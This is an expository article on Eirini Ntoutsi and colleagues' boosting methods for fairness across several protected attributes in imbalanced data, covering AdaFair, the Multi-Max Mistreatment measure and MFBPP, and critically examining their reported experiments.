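# Eirini Ntoutsi's work on fairness for several protected attributes at once

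## Background: rare outcomes, unequal errors and boosting for one protected attribute

Fairness-aware machine learning deals with discrimination by predictive models. These are mostly classifiers, programs that learn from past cases with known outcomes to sort new cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which such decisions should not discriminate. Researchers usually reduce it to two values, one for a protected group (women, say) and one for a non-protected group (men), and compare how the classifier performs on each group. Most methods handle one protected attribute at a time. The computer scientist Eirini Ntoutsi and several co-authors have tried to handle more than one together, in data where one of the two outcomes is rare.

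Ntoutsi took up a professorship in Munich in August 2022 after posts in Hannover and Berlin, and supervised Arjun Roy's doctoral research in Berlin, according to two short profiles, SIGAPP France's *Eirini Ntoutsi* and Bundeswehr University Munich's *Arjun Roy*. Their co-author Vasileios Iosifidis wrote a doctoral thesis in Hannover on fairness and class imbalance. Much of their joint work belongs to BIAS, a project of philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists that the Volkswagen Foundation funded from December 2018 to late 2022. On the project's web page, *Bias and Discrimination in Big Data and Algorithmic Processing* (Freie Universität Berlin), the computer scientists argue for looking past single attributes because tuning a model for one may intensify discrimination on another. In *Bias and Discrimination in AI Systems*, a keynote on the move from single identity dimensions to "multi-discrimination",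 Ntoutsi (2023) said that human identities have many dimensions and that discrimination can arise from a combination such as gender, race and age, whereas most existing methods look at one. Ntoutsi (2025), in *The Multifaced Nature of Bias in AI*, still found that most methods for reducing bias addressed a single attribute.

### Error rates, gaps and rare outcomes

A classifier with two classes can make two kinds of error. Take one that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, with high earners as the positive class. Its false negative rate is the share of high earners it labels as low earners, and its false positive rate is the share of low earners it labels as high earners. The true positive rate is the share of high earners it labels correctly, which is 100% minus the false negative rate. The true negative rate is the share of low earners it labels correctly, which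 is 100% minus the false positive rate. The positive class is the one labeled "+" in the data and is usually the rarer outcome. It isn't necessarily a desirable one, since in one of the datasets below it stands for a new arrest.

An error-rate gap is the protected group's rate minus the non-protected group's rate. Disparate mistreatment, the measure of unfairness on which most of this work rests, adds the two gaps without their signs:

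disparate mistreatment = |gap in false negative rate| + |gap in false positive rate|

Disparate mistreatment runs from 0 to 2. If a classifier misses 60% of high-earning women and 45% of high-earning men, and wrongly labels 5% of low-earning women and 10% of low-earning men as high earners, the gaps are +0.15 and −0.05, and the measure is 0.20.

When one outcome is much rarer than the other (class imbalance), a classifier can be accurate and fair by the usual measures without finding any of the rare cases. The Bank dataset, a standard test case, records the marketing campaigns of a Portuguese bank, and its positive class consists of the customers who took out a term deposit. *Multi-fairness under class-imbalance* (Roy, Iosifidis and Ntoutsi, 2021) puts the ratio at 1 such customer to 8.9 others. A classifier that labels everybody "no" is therefore right in 8.9 cases out of 9.9, or about 90%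 of the time. It misses every customer who took out a deposit, so its false negative rate is 100% for married and unmarried customers alike. Its false positive rate is 0% for both groups. Since neither rate differs between the groups, disparate mistreatment is exactly zero.

Balanced error is the unweighted average of the false negative rate and the false positive rate, so each class counts equally however few members it has. The classifier that always answers "no" therefore has a balanced error of 50%, no better than a coin toss.

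Positive cases are often even scarcer in the protected groups. In the Adult census data, Roy and colleagues count one woman for every two men among the high earners. Among the customers in the Bank data who took a deposit, people aged 25 or under or 60 or over are outnumbered 23 to 1. A learning algorithm that minimises overall error can therefore misclassify the protected group's positive cases with almost no increase in that error. Adding a fairness requirement does not necessarily prevent this, because a classifier that fails both groups equally also has equal error rates.

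### From AdaBoost to AdaFair

Boosting, the technique that Ntoutsi's group adapted to this problem, builds a strong classifier out of many weak ones. In the standard algorithm, AdaBoost, the weak ones can be decision stumps, which sort cases by a single question such as "more than twelve years of schooling?". Every training case starts with the same weight. In each round the algorithm fits a stump to the weighted cases, adds up the weight of the cases that the stump gets wrong (call this total err), and gives the stump a vote of size

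α = ½ ln((1 − err) / err)

It then multiplies the weights of misclassified cases by e^α and those of correctly classified cases by e^−α, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. With err = 0.2, α is about 0.69, so the misclassified cases double in weight and the others halve. After rescaling, the misclassified cases carry half of the total weight, so the next stump can only score well if it gets a good part of them right. At the end, all the stumps vote, with each vote weighted by that stump's α, and the sign of the sum decides the class.

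This procedure does not refer to groups. If the mistakes fall mainly on high-earning women, those women gain weight as individual hard cases, at the same rate as anyone else. *AdaFair* (Iosifidis and Ntoutsi, 2019) added a second reason for gaining weight, and *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (Iosifidis, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2022) extended the method. The researchers suspected that unfairness is easier to correct in a series of simple models than in one complex model.

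After each round, AdaFair computes the error-rate gaps of the partial ensemble, meaning the weighted vote of all the stumps trained so far. Suppose this vote misses 60% of high-earning women and 30% of high-earning men, a gap of +0.30. Every high-earning woman whom the latest stump misclassified then has her weight multiplied by 1.30, on top of the AdaBoost factor. Misclassified high-earning men get the AdaBoost factor alone. With a gap of −0.30 the men would get the bonus and the women would not. The gap in false positive rates works the same way for low earners, so in each round at most one group per class receives extra weight, and which group it is can change from round to round. In symbols:

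new weight = old weight × (1 + |gap|) × e^(−α·y·h(x)) / Z

Here y is the true class and h(x) the latest stump's answer, both written as +1 or −1, and Z does the rescaling. For cases that earn no bonus, the bracket is simply 1. (Iosifidis and colleagues print the error-rate gaps the other way round, non-protected minus protected, but their rule for handing out the bonus only makes sense with the order that Roy and colleagues use.)

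The word "cumulative" in the titles refers to the partial ensemble, which is all the stumps trained so far. A single stump is crude and may misclassify women more often in one round and men more often in the next, so weights based on each stump's own error gap would swing back and forth. The partial ensemble's combined vote changes more slowly, and its fairness is what matters in the end.

The bonus disturbs AdaBoost's arithmetic, so the 2022 version derives a new formula for α. Iosifidis and colleagues show that the finished ensemble's error on the training data is at most the product of all the Z values divided by a constant. Keeping Z small in each round therefore keeps the bound low, and minimising an upper estimate of Z gives

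α = ½ ln(W_right / W_wrong)

where the two W's are the total weights of the correctly and wrongly classified cases after the fairness bonus. Training stops early if W_right no longer exceeds W_wrong. The proof concerns training error only. It gives no guarantee that the gap between the groups closes, which is a matter for experiment.

None of this deals with class imbalance directly. AdaFair does that after training, by choosing how many of the stumps to keep. For every possible cut-off it computes

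c × balanced error + (1 − c) × ordinary error + unfairness

and keeps the partial ensemble with the lowest total. The user sets c between 0 and 1; with c = 1, ordinary error drops out. Iosifidis and colleagues also tried to build the correction for imbalance into the training itself, with separate costs for each class, but these interacted with the fairness bonus and made the model unstable.

The 2019 version defined unfairness only as disparate mistreatment, which it called equalized odds. The 2022 version lets the user choose among three notions. Statistical parity compares how often each group receives a positive prediction, whether or not the predictions are correct. Equal opportunity compares only false negative rates, while disparate mistreatment compares both false negative and false positive rates. Each notion has its own cumulative form and its own rule for the bonus. Under statistical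 parity, every misclassified member of the disadvantaged group receives the bonus, regardless of true class.

### What the experiments found

Iosifidis and colleagues tested AdaFair on four datasets, with one protected attribute in each.

| Dataset | Cases | Protected group | Positive class | Positive to negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 45,175 | women | income above $50,000 | 1 : 3.03 |
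| Bank | 40,004 | married people | took out a term deposit | 1 : 7.57 |
| Compas | 5,278 | women | re-arrest within two years | 1 : 1.12 |
| KDD census | 299,285 | women | income above $50,000 | 1 : 15.11 |

(The Bank ratio differs slightly from the 1 to 8.9 that Roy and colleagues give, and the text beside the table gives 11% to 89%, or about 1 to 8. The argument about imbalance holds for all three.) They split each dataset at random into a training half and a test half, did this ten times and averaged the results. All the boosting methods ran for 200 rounds. AdaFair used decision stumps, c = 1, and a third of the training half as a validation set for choosing the cut-off.

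The comparison on disparate mistreatment included four rival methods. AdaBoost accounts for neither fairness nor class imbalance. SMOTEBoost addresses only imbalance, by generating synthetic examples of the rare class in every round. A method by Zafar and colleagues adds fairness constraints to logistic regression, and one by Krasanakis and colleagues repeatedly reweights the training cases on the assumption that unobserved, fairer labels underlie the recorded ones.

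KDD census, the most imbalanced dataset, gave the clearest result. Disparate mistreatment was 28% for AdaBoost and 36% for SMOTEBoost, so correcting the class imbalance did not improve fairness. AdaFair and the method of Krasanakis and colleagues both reduced disparate mistreatment to 2%. AdaFair correctly identified more than 65% of the high earners in both groups. The other method identified fewer than 20% of them and nearly all the low earners, which makes it close to a classifier that labels everyone a low earner. The method of Zafar and colleagues produced no result on this dataset because it failed to find workable parameters.

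The same pattern shows up more mildly on Bank, where all three fairness-aware methods had low disparate mistreatment. AdaFair's true positive rate was almost 29 points above that of the next best of them, for married and unmarried customers alike, at a price of 6 to 7 points in the true negative rate. (Iosifidis and colleagues print such differences with a percent sign, though their sizes only make sense as percentage points.)

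The method of Krasanakis and colleagues had lower disparate mistreatment than AdaFair on Adult and Compas. On Adult, its disparate mistreatment was the lowest of any method and 2 points below AdaFair's, but AdaFair's true positive rate was 29 points higher for women and 20 points higher for men. On Compas, its disparate mistreatment was 3.5 points lower than AdaFair's and its balanced accuracy was slightly higher, but its results varied more between splits than those of any other method. AdaFair is designed for imbalanced data, so it has little advantage on Compas, where the classes are nearly balanced.

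AdaFair's results were more mixed under the other two notions of fairness, statistical parity and equal opportunity. It had the best statistical parity on all four datasets, but SMOTEBoost had higher balanced accuracy on the three imbalanced ones, by 2 to 5 points. Iosifidis and colleagues attribute this to statistical parity itself, which pushes the groups' prediction rates together regardless of people's true classes. On equal opportunity, AdaFair performed about as well as FAE, an earlier ensemble method from the same research group. On the Bank dataset, FAE correctly identified 17 points more of the positive cases in both groups, but 17 and 10 points fewer of the negative ones.

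To test the cumulative measure, Iosifidis and colleagues ran a version of AdaFair that set the bonus by the latest stump's gap alone. The paper reports that disparate mistreatment rose by 20% on Compas, 59% on Bank, 78% on Adult and 80% on KDD census. These too must be percentage points, because the standard version's figure on KDD census was only 2%. The plots show that disparate mistreatment rose because the single-stump gaps swing widely until the end of training, while the cumulative ones settle between −0.05 and +0.05. This is the best evidence in the paper that the cumulative measure makes AdaFair fairer, since the two versions differ in nothing else.

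The reweighting makes AdaFair fair, but a good part of its success with the rare class comes from the choice of cut-off afterwards. When Iosifidis and colleagues moved c from 0 to 1, so that balanced error replaced ordinary error in that choice, the true positive rate on KDD census rose by 27 points in both groups and the true negative rate fell by 4. Disparate mistreatment stayed low throughout. This matters for the comparison with Krasanakis and colleagues, because AdaFair's cut-off was chosen for balanced error, while their method optimises overall accuracy and ran with its default settings. That difference cannot explain the whole gap, though. Without the 27 points, AdaFair would still find around 40% of the high earners on KDD census, about twice the share found by the other method.

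The size of the effect also changed between versions. In 2019 Iosifidis and Ntoutsi reported true positive rates above 80% on KDD census, and a loss of 15 to 52 points when they removed the cumulative measure. Their code page notes that they now choose the cut-off on a validation set instead of the training data, which is sounder. The 2019 version also gave more weight to mistakes that a stump made with high confidence, but the 2022 formulas do not. This change may explain some of the drop, because in 2019 the extra weighting alone cut errors on the rare class of KDD census by 23 points.

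All these results concern one protected attribute with two values. A model that AdaFair has made fair by sex may still be unfair by race or age. In an independent study of 11 methods for improving fairness, *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen and Sarro (2023) found that working on one attribute reduced fairness on the attributes not considered in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in up to 88.3%. Iosifidis and colleagues name "combined discrimination", an idea they take from law, as future work, but the group had already circulated a first attempt at handling several attributes. Roy and colleagues, who class AdaFair as a method for "mono-discrimination", wrote that paper in 2021 and presented it at a conference in October 2022. Their method keeps AdaFair's cumulative reweighting and replaces the single gap with the worst gap over all the protected attributes.

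## How the 2022 method measures and reduces unfairness across attributes

Roy and colleagues designed their method for data in which few cases are positive and few of those positive cases belong to a protected group. They report ratios of 1 to 2 for women and 1 to 6 for non-white people in Adult, and 1 to 23 for young or old customers in Bank. These ratios seem to describe the whole datasets rather than the positive cases. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, counted nearly the same ratios over everyone in the data. *Identifying Reasons for Bias* (2023), on explaining individual decisions, and *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (2022), on adding synthetic cases to imbalanced data, count the positive cases separately.

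| Protected group | Ratio that Roy and colleagues give for positives | Ratio in the whole dataset | Ratio among positives, from the other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (Adult) | 1 : 2 | 1 : 2.0 | 1 : 5.6 |
| Non-white people (Adult) | 1 : 6 | 1 : 6.2 | 1 : 10.2 |
| Young or old customers (Bank) | 1 : 23 | 1 : 21.6 | 1 : 6.5 |

With the corrected ratios, the problem is worse in Adult and milder in Bank, where 36% of the young or old customers took a deposit, compared with 11% of the others. The reason for the method still holds, because these groups of positives are small. Bank contains 709 young or old depositors among 45,211 customers, so a classifier that missed all of them would lose only 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. Missing all 1,001 non-white high earners in Adult would lower accuracy by 2.2 points.

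### Multi-Max Mistreatment

The measure that Roy and colleagues propose, Multi-Max Mistreatment (MMM), is the largest error-rate gap on any protected attribute in either class:

MMM = max over attributes j of max( |gap in false negative rate for j|, |gap in false positive rate for j| )

It runs from 0 to 1. The inner "max" replaces the sum in disparate mistreatment. Suppose a classifier's gaps in false negative and false positive rates are 0.15 and 0.15 for sex, and 0.28 and 0.01 for race. Disparate mistreatment is 0.30 for sex and 0.29 for race, so sex looks like the slightly bigger problem. But each person has only one true class and can suffer only one of the two errors. A non-white high earner faces a false negative rate 28 points above that of white high earners, and the small gap among low earners does nothing to reduce it. The inner "max" gives 0.28 for race and 0.15 for sex.

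The outer "max" does the same across attributes. If a classifier's largest gaps are 0.02 for sex, 0.02 for age and 0.26 for race, their average is 0.10. A second classifier with a gap of 0.12 on all three attributes has a higher average but scores better on MMM, because its worst gap is less than half as large. Le Quy and colleagues suggest that correcting unfairness on one attribute may also reduce it on another when the two are related in the data, as sex and race are in Adult. Measuring every attribute shows whether this happens.

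A low MMM also limits disparate mistreatment, the older measure. For any attribute, disparate mistreatment is at most twice the larger of the attribute's two gaps, so an MMM of 0.05 guarantees disparate mistreatment of 0.10 or less on every attribute. Because MMM is a maximum, it depends only on the largest gap. A classifier with gaps of 0.10 on three attributes scores the same as one with a gap of 0.10 on one attribute and none on the other two. MMM also compares only whole groups, such as women with men, and doesn't measure unfairness to subgroups such as non-white women.

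Roy and colleagues call a classifier MMM-fair if its MMM is no greater than a tolerance threshold, μ. The algorithm also uses μ in training, giving no one extra weight for a gap of μ or less. With μ = 0.05 it would ignore a gap of 0.04, and with μ = 0 it responds to every gap. AdaFair has an equivalent threshold, which Iosifidis and colleagues set to zero in their experiments.

### Three objectives

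MMM cannot be the only goal, because the classifier that answers "no" to everybody has an MMM of exactly zero. The algorithm that Roy and colleagues built around the measure, MFBPP (Multi-Fair Boosting Post Pareto), therefore has three objectives, and lower is better for each of them:

- overall error, the share of all cases that the classifier gets wrong;
- class difference, the absolute difference between the false negative rate and the false positive rate;
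- MMM.

On Bank, a classifier that always predicts "no" has an overall error of only about 12%, calculated from Le Quy and colleagues' class ratio, but its class difference is 1, the worst possible value. A coin toss has a class difference and an MMM of 0, but an overall error of 50%. Only a classifier that has learned something about both classes can do well on all three measures.

The class difference measures the gap between the false negative and false positive rates, while the balanced error that AdaFair uses is their average. Error rates of 20% and 20% give the same balanced error as 35% and 5%, but the class differences are 0 and 0.30. Overall error is a weighted average of the two rates, so when the class difference is zero, all three are equal. An overall error of 20% then means that the classifier finds 80% of the positive cases, however rare they are.

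### One round of training

As in AdaBoost, every training case starts with the same weight. Each round then has five steps:

1. Fit a decision stump to the weighted cases and give it a vote, α.
2. Add the stump to the partial ensemble. From the ensemble's combined vote, compute the false negative gap and the false positive gap for every protected attribute, following AdaFair's cumulative measure.
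3. For each person whom the stump misclassified, find the gaps that apply. A gap applies if it concerns the person's true class and the person belongs to the group with the higher error rate.
4. Multiply the person's weight by the usual AdaBoost factor and by 1 plus the largest applicable gap. If no gap applies, use the AdaBoost factor alone.
5. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.

In symbols, for a misclassified person to whom at least one gap applies:

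new weight = old weight × max over applicable gaps (1 + |gap|) × e^(−α·y·h(x)) / Z

Take a round in which the partial ensemble misses women among the high earners more often than men, with a gap of 0.15, and non-white people more often than white people, with a gap of 0.22. The stump's weighted error is 0.3. AdaBoost's formula gives α = ½ ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.42, so the weight of a missed case rises by a factor of e^0.42, or about 1.53. Before rescaling, the factors for missed high earners are:

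| Missed high earner | Applicable gaps | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| White man | none | 1.53 |
| White woman | 0.15 | 1.53 × 1.15 = 1.76 |
| Non-white man | 0.22 | 1.53 × 1.22 = 1.86 |
| Non-white woman | 0.15 and 0.22 | 1.53 × 1.22 = 1.86 |

(The products use the unrounded value, 1.5275.) The non-white woman gets only the larger of the two bonuses; multiplying them would have given her 2.14. The algorithm therefore gives her the same weight as a non-white man until the gap for sex becomes the larger one. The algorithm does the same calculation for low earners whom the stump wrongly labels as high earners, using the false positive gaps.

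Taking the maximum limits the bonus to a factor of 2, however many attributes there are. A product would grow with each attribute added, and five gaps of 0.20 would give a factor of 2.49. Taking the maximum also keeps the training in line with the measure, since both depend on the worst gap. *MMM-fair* (Swati, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a later toolkit built on MFBPP. Its gradient-boosting option combines the attributes with softmax weights, a smoother alternative to the maximum that lets smaller gaps keep some influence.

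### Why late rounds can overshoot

AdaBoost gives misclassified and correctly classified cases equal total weight, and the fairness bonus shifts that balance towards the misclassified ones. If every misclassified case in the example had earned the factor 1.22, together they would hold 55% of the total weight. The effect compounds for anyone the stumps misclassify repeatedly. If the figures stayed the same for ten rounds, the weight of a non-white woman misclassified every time would grow about 500-fold before rescaling, compared with about 70-fold in AdaBoost.

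That is useful when the ensemble can learn something from her case, but harmful when her record contains a mistake or is very unusual. Li and Bradic (2015), in *Boosting in the presence of outliers*, attribute AdaBoost's sensitivity to such cases to the lack of any limit on the weight of misclassified observations. The algorithm repeatedly fits outliers and so learns a distorted picture of the data. Roy and colleagues call this overshooting. They expected their bonus to make it worse, because after a certain point further rounds would focus on a few hard cases and worsen the results for everyone else. On Adult and Bank, the class difference did fall at first and then rise again.

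Li and Bradic's remedy is to change the loss function so that a case loses weight again once the ensemble is badly wrong about it, which reduces the influence of outliers. This would be risky in fairness work because, as they point out, a very small subgroup can look like a set of outliers within its class. The algorithm might then neglect the few non-white high earners whom Roy and colleagues added the bonus to help. MFBPP does not reduce weights in this way. It runs all the boosting rounds and then selects how many stumps to keep.

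### Choosing a round

The partial ensemble after each round could serve as the final classifier, so a run of 200 rounds yields 200 candidates. MFBPP computes the three objectives for each candidate and discards it if another is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front.

Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, are on the front. A has the lowest overall error, B the smallest class difference and C the lowest MMM, so none of them dominates another. A fourth candidate with values of 0.20, 0.06 and 0.08 would not be on the front, because B has lower values on all three objectives.

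| Candidate | Overall error | Class difference | MMM | Pseudo-weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29, 0.40, 0.31 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0, 0.44, 0.56 | 0.36 |

MFBPP chooses among the survivors using pseudo-weights, a technique from multi-objective optimisation that shows which objectives a candidate is strongest on. For each objective, the algorithm divides the distance between the candidate's value and the worst value on the front by the distance between the worst and best values. B's overall error is 0.19, the worst is 0.30, and the distance from worst to best is 0.15, so B scores (0.30 − 0.19) / 0.15 = 0.73. B also scores 1 for class difference and 0.79 for MMM. Dividing each score by their sum, 2.52, gives B pseudo-weights of 0.29, 0.40 and 0.31.

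The score then adds up the three objectives, each discounted by its pseudo-weight w:

score = sum over the three objectives of (1 − w) × value

For B this is 0.71 × 0.19 + 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.69 × 0.05, or about 0.20. MFBPP picks the candidate with the lowest score, so it would keep B. The discount works against candidates with uneven results. A does well only on overall error, so the formula removes that value from the sum and counts A's two bad values in full.

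Roy and colleagues present the lack of tuning in this procedure as an advantage, but the procedure still contains a judgement about how much each measure matters. The score adds the raw values together, so apart from the discount, a point of overall error counts as much as a point of class difference or of MMM. A bank or a court might well weigh them differently. The pseudo-weights also depend on the best and worst values on the front, so a single extreme candidate can change the scores of all the others.

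A user can state their preferences among the three objectives as three numbers that sum to 1. MFBPP then uses these numbers instead of the score and picks the candidate whose pseudo-weights are closest to them, measured by the sum of the three absolute differences. In the example, a user who cares only about overall error (1, 0, 0) gets A, one who cares only about MMM (0, 0, 1) gets C, and one who weighs all three equally gets B.

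In the fourth case, a user who cares only about class difference (0, 1, 0) also gets C, even though B's class difference is half as large. Pseudo-weights are shares of a candidate's total strength, and B is strong on every objective, so class difference makes up only 0.40 of its total, compared with 0.44 for C. A long run will often produce a candidate that fits the preference better than either B or C. Even so, the three numbers describe a balance between objectives and don't guarantee the best available value on the one the user cares about most.

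The 2025 toolkit gives the user more direct control. According to Swati and colleagues, it plots the Pareto front, and the user usually picks a point after looking at the actual values. Automatic selection differs from the 2022 procedure because it considers all the rounds by default and applies the Pareto filter only on request, according to the toolkit's documentation, PyPI's *A multi-objective multi-fairness boosting classifier*. Without the filter, a very poor round can set the "worst" value for an objective and so shift every candidate's pseudo-weights.

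Roy and colleagues split each dataset into a training half and a test half. They do not describe separate validation data for choosing the round, which the 2022 version of AdaFair uses. If MFBPP chooses the round using its training cases, the candidates will tend to look fairer than they are, because every round of reweighting aims to close the gaps on those same cases. Results on the test half would still be a valid measure of the chosen classifier, but a different round might have done better. Validation data also have a drawback when groups are this small. Half of the Bank data contains about 350 young or old depositors, and a third of that half, the share that AdaFair sets aside, contains only about 120. A false negative rate of 25% measured on 120 people has a standard error of about four points, which is as large as some of the gaps the method is meant to close.

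## What the experiments found, and what fairness cost

Roy and colleagues tested MFBPP on Adult, Bank, Compas and a fourth dataset, Credit, which describes borrowers. Positive cases are rare in all of them except Compas. They randomly split each dataset into training and test halves ten times and ran 500 rounds of boosting each time.

The experiments compared MFBPP with six other methods. AdaFair handles only one protected attribute, so it was trained on sex for Adult and Credit, marital status for Bank and race for Compas. The other five can handle several attributes. FairCons is Zafar and colleagues' method from the AdaFair experiments, with constraints for each attribute. FairLearn also adds constraints for each attribute to logistic regression, but treats the conflict between fairness and accuracy as a two-player game. MiniMax is designed to minimise the error of whichever group has the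 highest error, and MI-Fair has a similar aim. The sixth method, W-ERM, was very slow.

Besides MMM and overall accuracy, the comparison uses worst-group accuracy and the geometric mean. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest share of positive cases that a classifier finds in any protected group. The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, so it is zero for a classifier that always predicts "no".

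### MFBPP against its rivals

MFBPP's MMM was 0.05 on Adult, 0.08 on Bank, 0.01 on Credit and 0.04 on Compas. FairLearn had a lower MMM on Bank, but it found only 21% of the positive cases in the worst-served group. MI-Fair performed about as well as MFBPP on Bank and Compas but much worse on Adult.

| Measure | Dataset | MFBPP | MI-Fair | FairLearn | Best of the six rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
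| Accuracy | Adult | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 (MiniMax) |
| | Bank | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 (FairCons) |
| | Credit | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 (MiniMax) |
| | Compas | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 (MI-Fair, MiniMax) |
| Worst-group accuracy | Adult | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.65 (MI-Fair) |
| | Bank | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.69 (MI-Fair) |
| | Credit | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.59 (MI-Fair) |
| | Compas | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 (MI-Fair) |
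| Geometric mean | Adult | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 (AdaFair, MiniMax) |
| | Bank | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.82 (MI-Fair) |
| | Credit | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.68 (MI-Fair) |
| | Compas | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.68 (MI-Fair) |

MFBPP's strongest result is its worst-group accuracy on Adult, where it leads by 14 points. It leads by 6 points on Credit and by only 3 on Bank and Compas. Chance could account for much of the lead on Bank. If the worst-served group there is the young or old depositors, each test half contains only about 350 of them, and their accuracy on a single split has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Averaging over ten splits reduces this error only partly, because the splits all draw on the same few hundred people.

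Roy and colleagues describe these results more favourably than their table warrants. They write that their methods beat the others "by far" on worst-group accuracy, by 5% to 21%. These are relative gains, and MFBPP's gain on Bank, about 4%, falls below the range. They also quote gains of 4% to 11% in the geometric mean on the three imbalanced datasets. Those figures match the gains of MFBP, a simplified version of the algorithm, on Bank and Adult. MFBPP itself gained about 7% on Adult and 3% on Credit, and on Bank it did slightly worse than MI-Fair. They call the loss of accuracy marginal, but on Bank it is 10 points against the most accurate rival.

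MI-Fair is therefore a serious competitor on every dataset except Adult. On Bank, its MMM is about the same as MFBPP's, its accuracy is 8 points higher and its geometric mean is slightly better, but its worst-group accuracy is 3 points lower. Its poor MMM on Adult may come from favouring the protected groups. Its accuracy and geometric mean there imply that it identified fewer than 60% of all high earners, yet it identified at least 65% in every protected group, so it probably did worst on white men. That gap would show up in MMM, which counts gaps in either direction, but not in worst-group accuracy, which covers only the protected groups.

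### What the choice of round contributes

Roy and colleagues also ran two simplified versions of their algorithm. MFB keeps all 500 stumps. MFBP chooses a round by pseudo-weights, as MFBPP does, but doesn't first discard candidates off the Pareto front.

| Dataset | Accuracy: MFB | MFBP | MFBPP | Geometric mean: MFB | MFBP | MFBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
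| Bank | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Credit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Compas | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

MFB had the lowest MMM of any method on all four datasets. On Bank, however, its accuracy was 0.36 and its geometric mean 0.41, both below the 0.50 that a coin toss would score. Roy and colleagues had expected this overshooting. The reweighting kept closing the gaps between groups long after the classifier had stopped predicting well for either group. Choosing an earlier round raised the accuracy to 0.85.

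Overshooting did not occur on every dataset. On Credit, the difference between the two classes' error rates was still falling in the last round, and MFB's worst-group accuracy of 0.68 was the highest of any method. Using a fixed number of rounds would be risky, because nobody can know in advance which pattern a new dataset will follow.

MFBP beats MFBPP on both accuracy and the geometric mean on Adult and Bank, by 3 to 5 points. Roy and colleagues prefer MFBPP because it has the lower MMM, but another user could reasonably prefer MFBP. The later toolkit skips the Pareto filter by default, so its default choice is closer to MFBP than to the method that gave the published MMM values.

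### Fairness against accuracy

MFBPP's accuracy is 5 points below that of the most accurate rival on Adult, 10 on Bank, 8 on Credit and 2 on Compas. Only part of this loss comes from treating groups equally. On Bank, the rivals all score between 0.88 and 0.91, about the same as a classifier that always predicts "no". Any method designed to identify the depositors will mislabel some of the far more numerous other customers and lose accuracy, even if it ignores groups.

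Comparing MFBP with MFBPP better isolates the effect of fairness on accuracy, because both use the same reweighting and take account of the rare class. The version with lower MMM is 4 points less accurate on Adult and Bank, 1 point less accurate on Compas, and 3 points more accurate on Credit. Users can also recover accuracy by changing their preferences. When Roy and colleagues set the preferences to accuracy alone, MFBPP selected rounds that were about as accurate as the best rivals on every dataset. Setting them to fairness alone gave MMM values similar to those of the fairest methods. Equal preferences gave a reasonable compromise, though the default score gave a better one.

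It is less clear whether each additional attribute reduces predictive performance further. In Chen and Sarro's study of 11 other methods, accuracy fell by an average of 2.1% when the methods worked on one attribute and 2.4% when they worked on two. The F1-score, which combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell by 0.8% with one attribute and 1.7% with two. They advise against reporting accuracy alone. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026), however, reports that its framework could still reduce disparity for gender and race together on Adult and Compas, but often with a more pronounced loss of accuracy.

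Roy and colleagues report neither the F1-score nor the share of positive predictions that are correct, which matters on Bank. The accuracy, geometric mean and class ratio imply that, among 1,000 customers, MFBPP would find about 80 of the 101 depositors and wrongly flag about 170 other customers. MI-Fair would find about 75 and wrongly flag about 85. Roughly one in three of MFBPP's positive predictions would be correct, compared with nearly one in two of MI-Fair's. The geometric mean barely reflects this difference because it measures false alarms as a share of the 899 customers who aren't depositors.

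### One class against the other

The same calculation on Adult shows what MFBPP gains by giving up accuracy. Among 1,000 people, about 250 of them high earners, MFBPP would correctly label about 200 of the high earners and MiniMax about 150. MFBPP would also mislabel about 145 low earners as high earners, compared with about 45 for MiniMax. MFBPP would therefore make about 50 fewer errors among high earners but 100 more among low earners. The net increase of about 50 errors per 1,000 people accounts for the 5-point difference in accuracy.

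Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the prediction is used for. For a bank, a false positive means a wasted call to a customer who doesn't want a deposit account. On Compas, where the positive class is a new arrest, a false positive could keep someone in jail. MFBPP's class-difference objective pushes the two error rates towards equality in both cases, unless the user states other preferences.

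In these experiments, making the algorithm fairer between groups also improved the balance between classes, at least until it overshot. When Roy and colleagues raised the tolerance threshold μ, so that the algorithm ignored larger gaps, the class difference grew on all three imbalanced datasets. The protected groups' positive cases had a very small share of the training weight at the start and a much larger share by the chosen round. Extra weight intended for high-earning women also increases the emphasis on high earners in general, so it corrects some of the class imbalance as a side effect.

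### One attribute against another

Fairness on one attribute did not always carry over to others. AdaFair, trained for fairness on marital status for Bank and on race for Compas, left a high MMM on both datasets because it had not reduced the gaps on the other attributes. On Adult and Credit, training for fairness on sex alone seemed to be enough. Roy and colleagues attribute this to a strong correlation between the protected attributes, citing chi-square tests with p-values close to zero.

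That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a chi-square test shows whether two attributes are related at all, and with tens of thousands of people even a slight relation gives a tiny p-value. Chen and Sarro measured the correlation between sex and race on a scale from −1 to 1 and found only 0.101 in Adult. In Compas, where AdaFair failed, the correlation was 0.068, not much lower and also statistically significant. Correlation may have helped on Adult, but it probably isn't the whole explanation.

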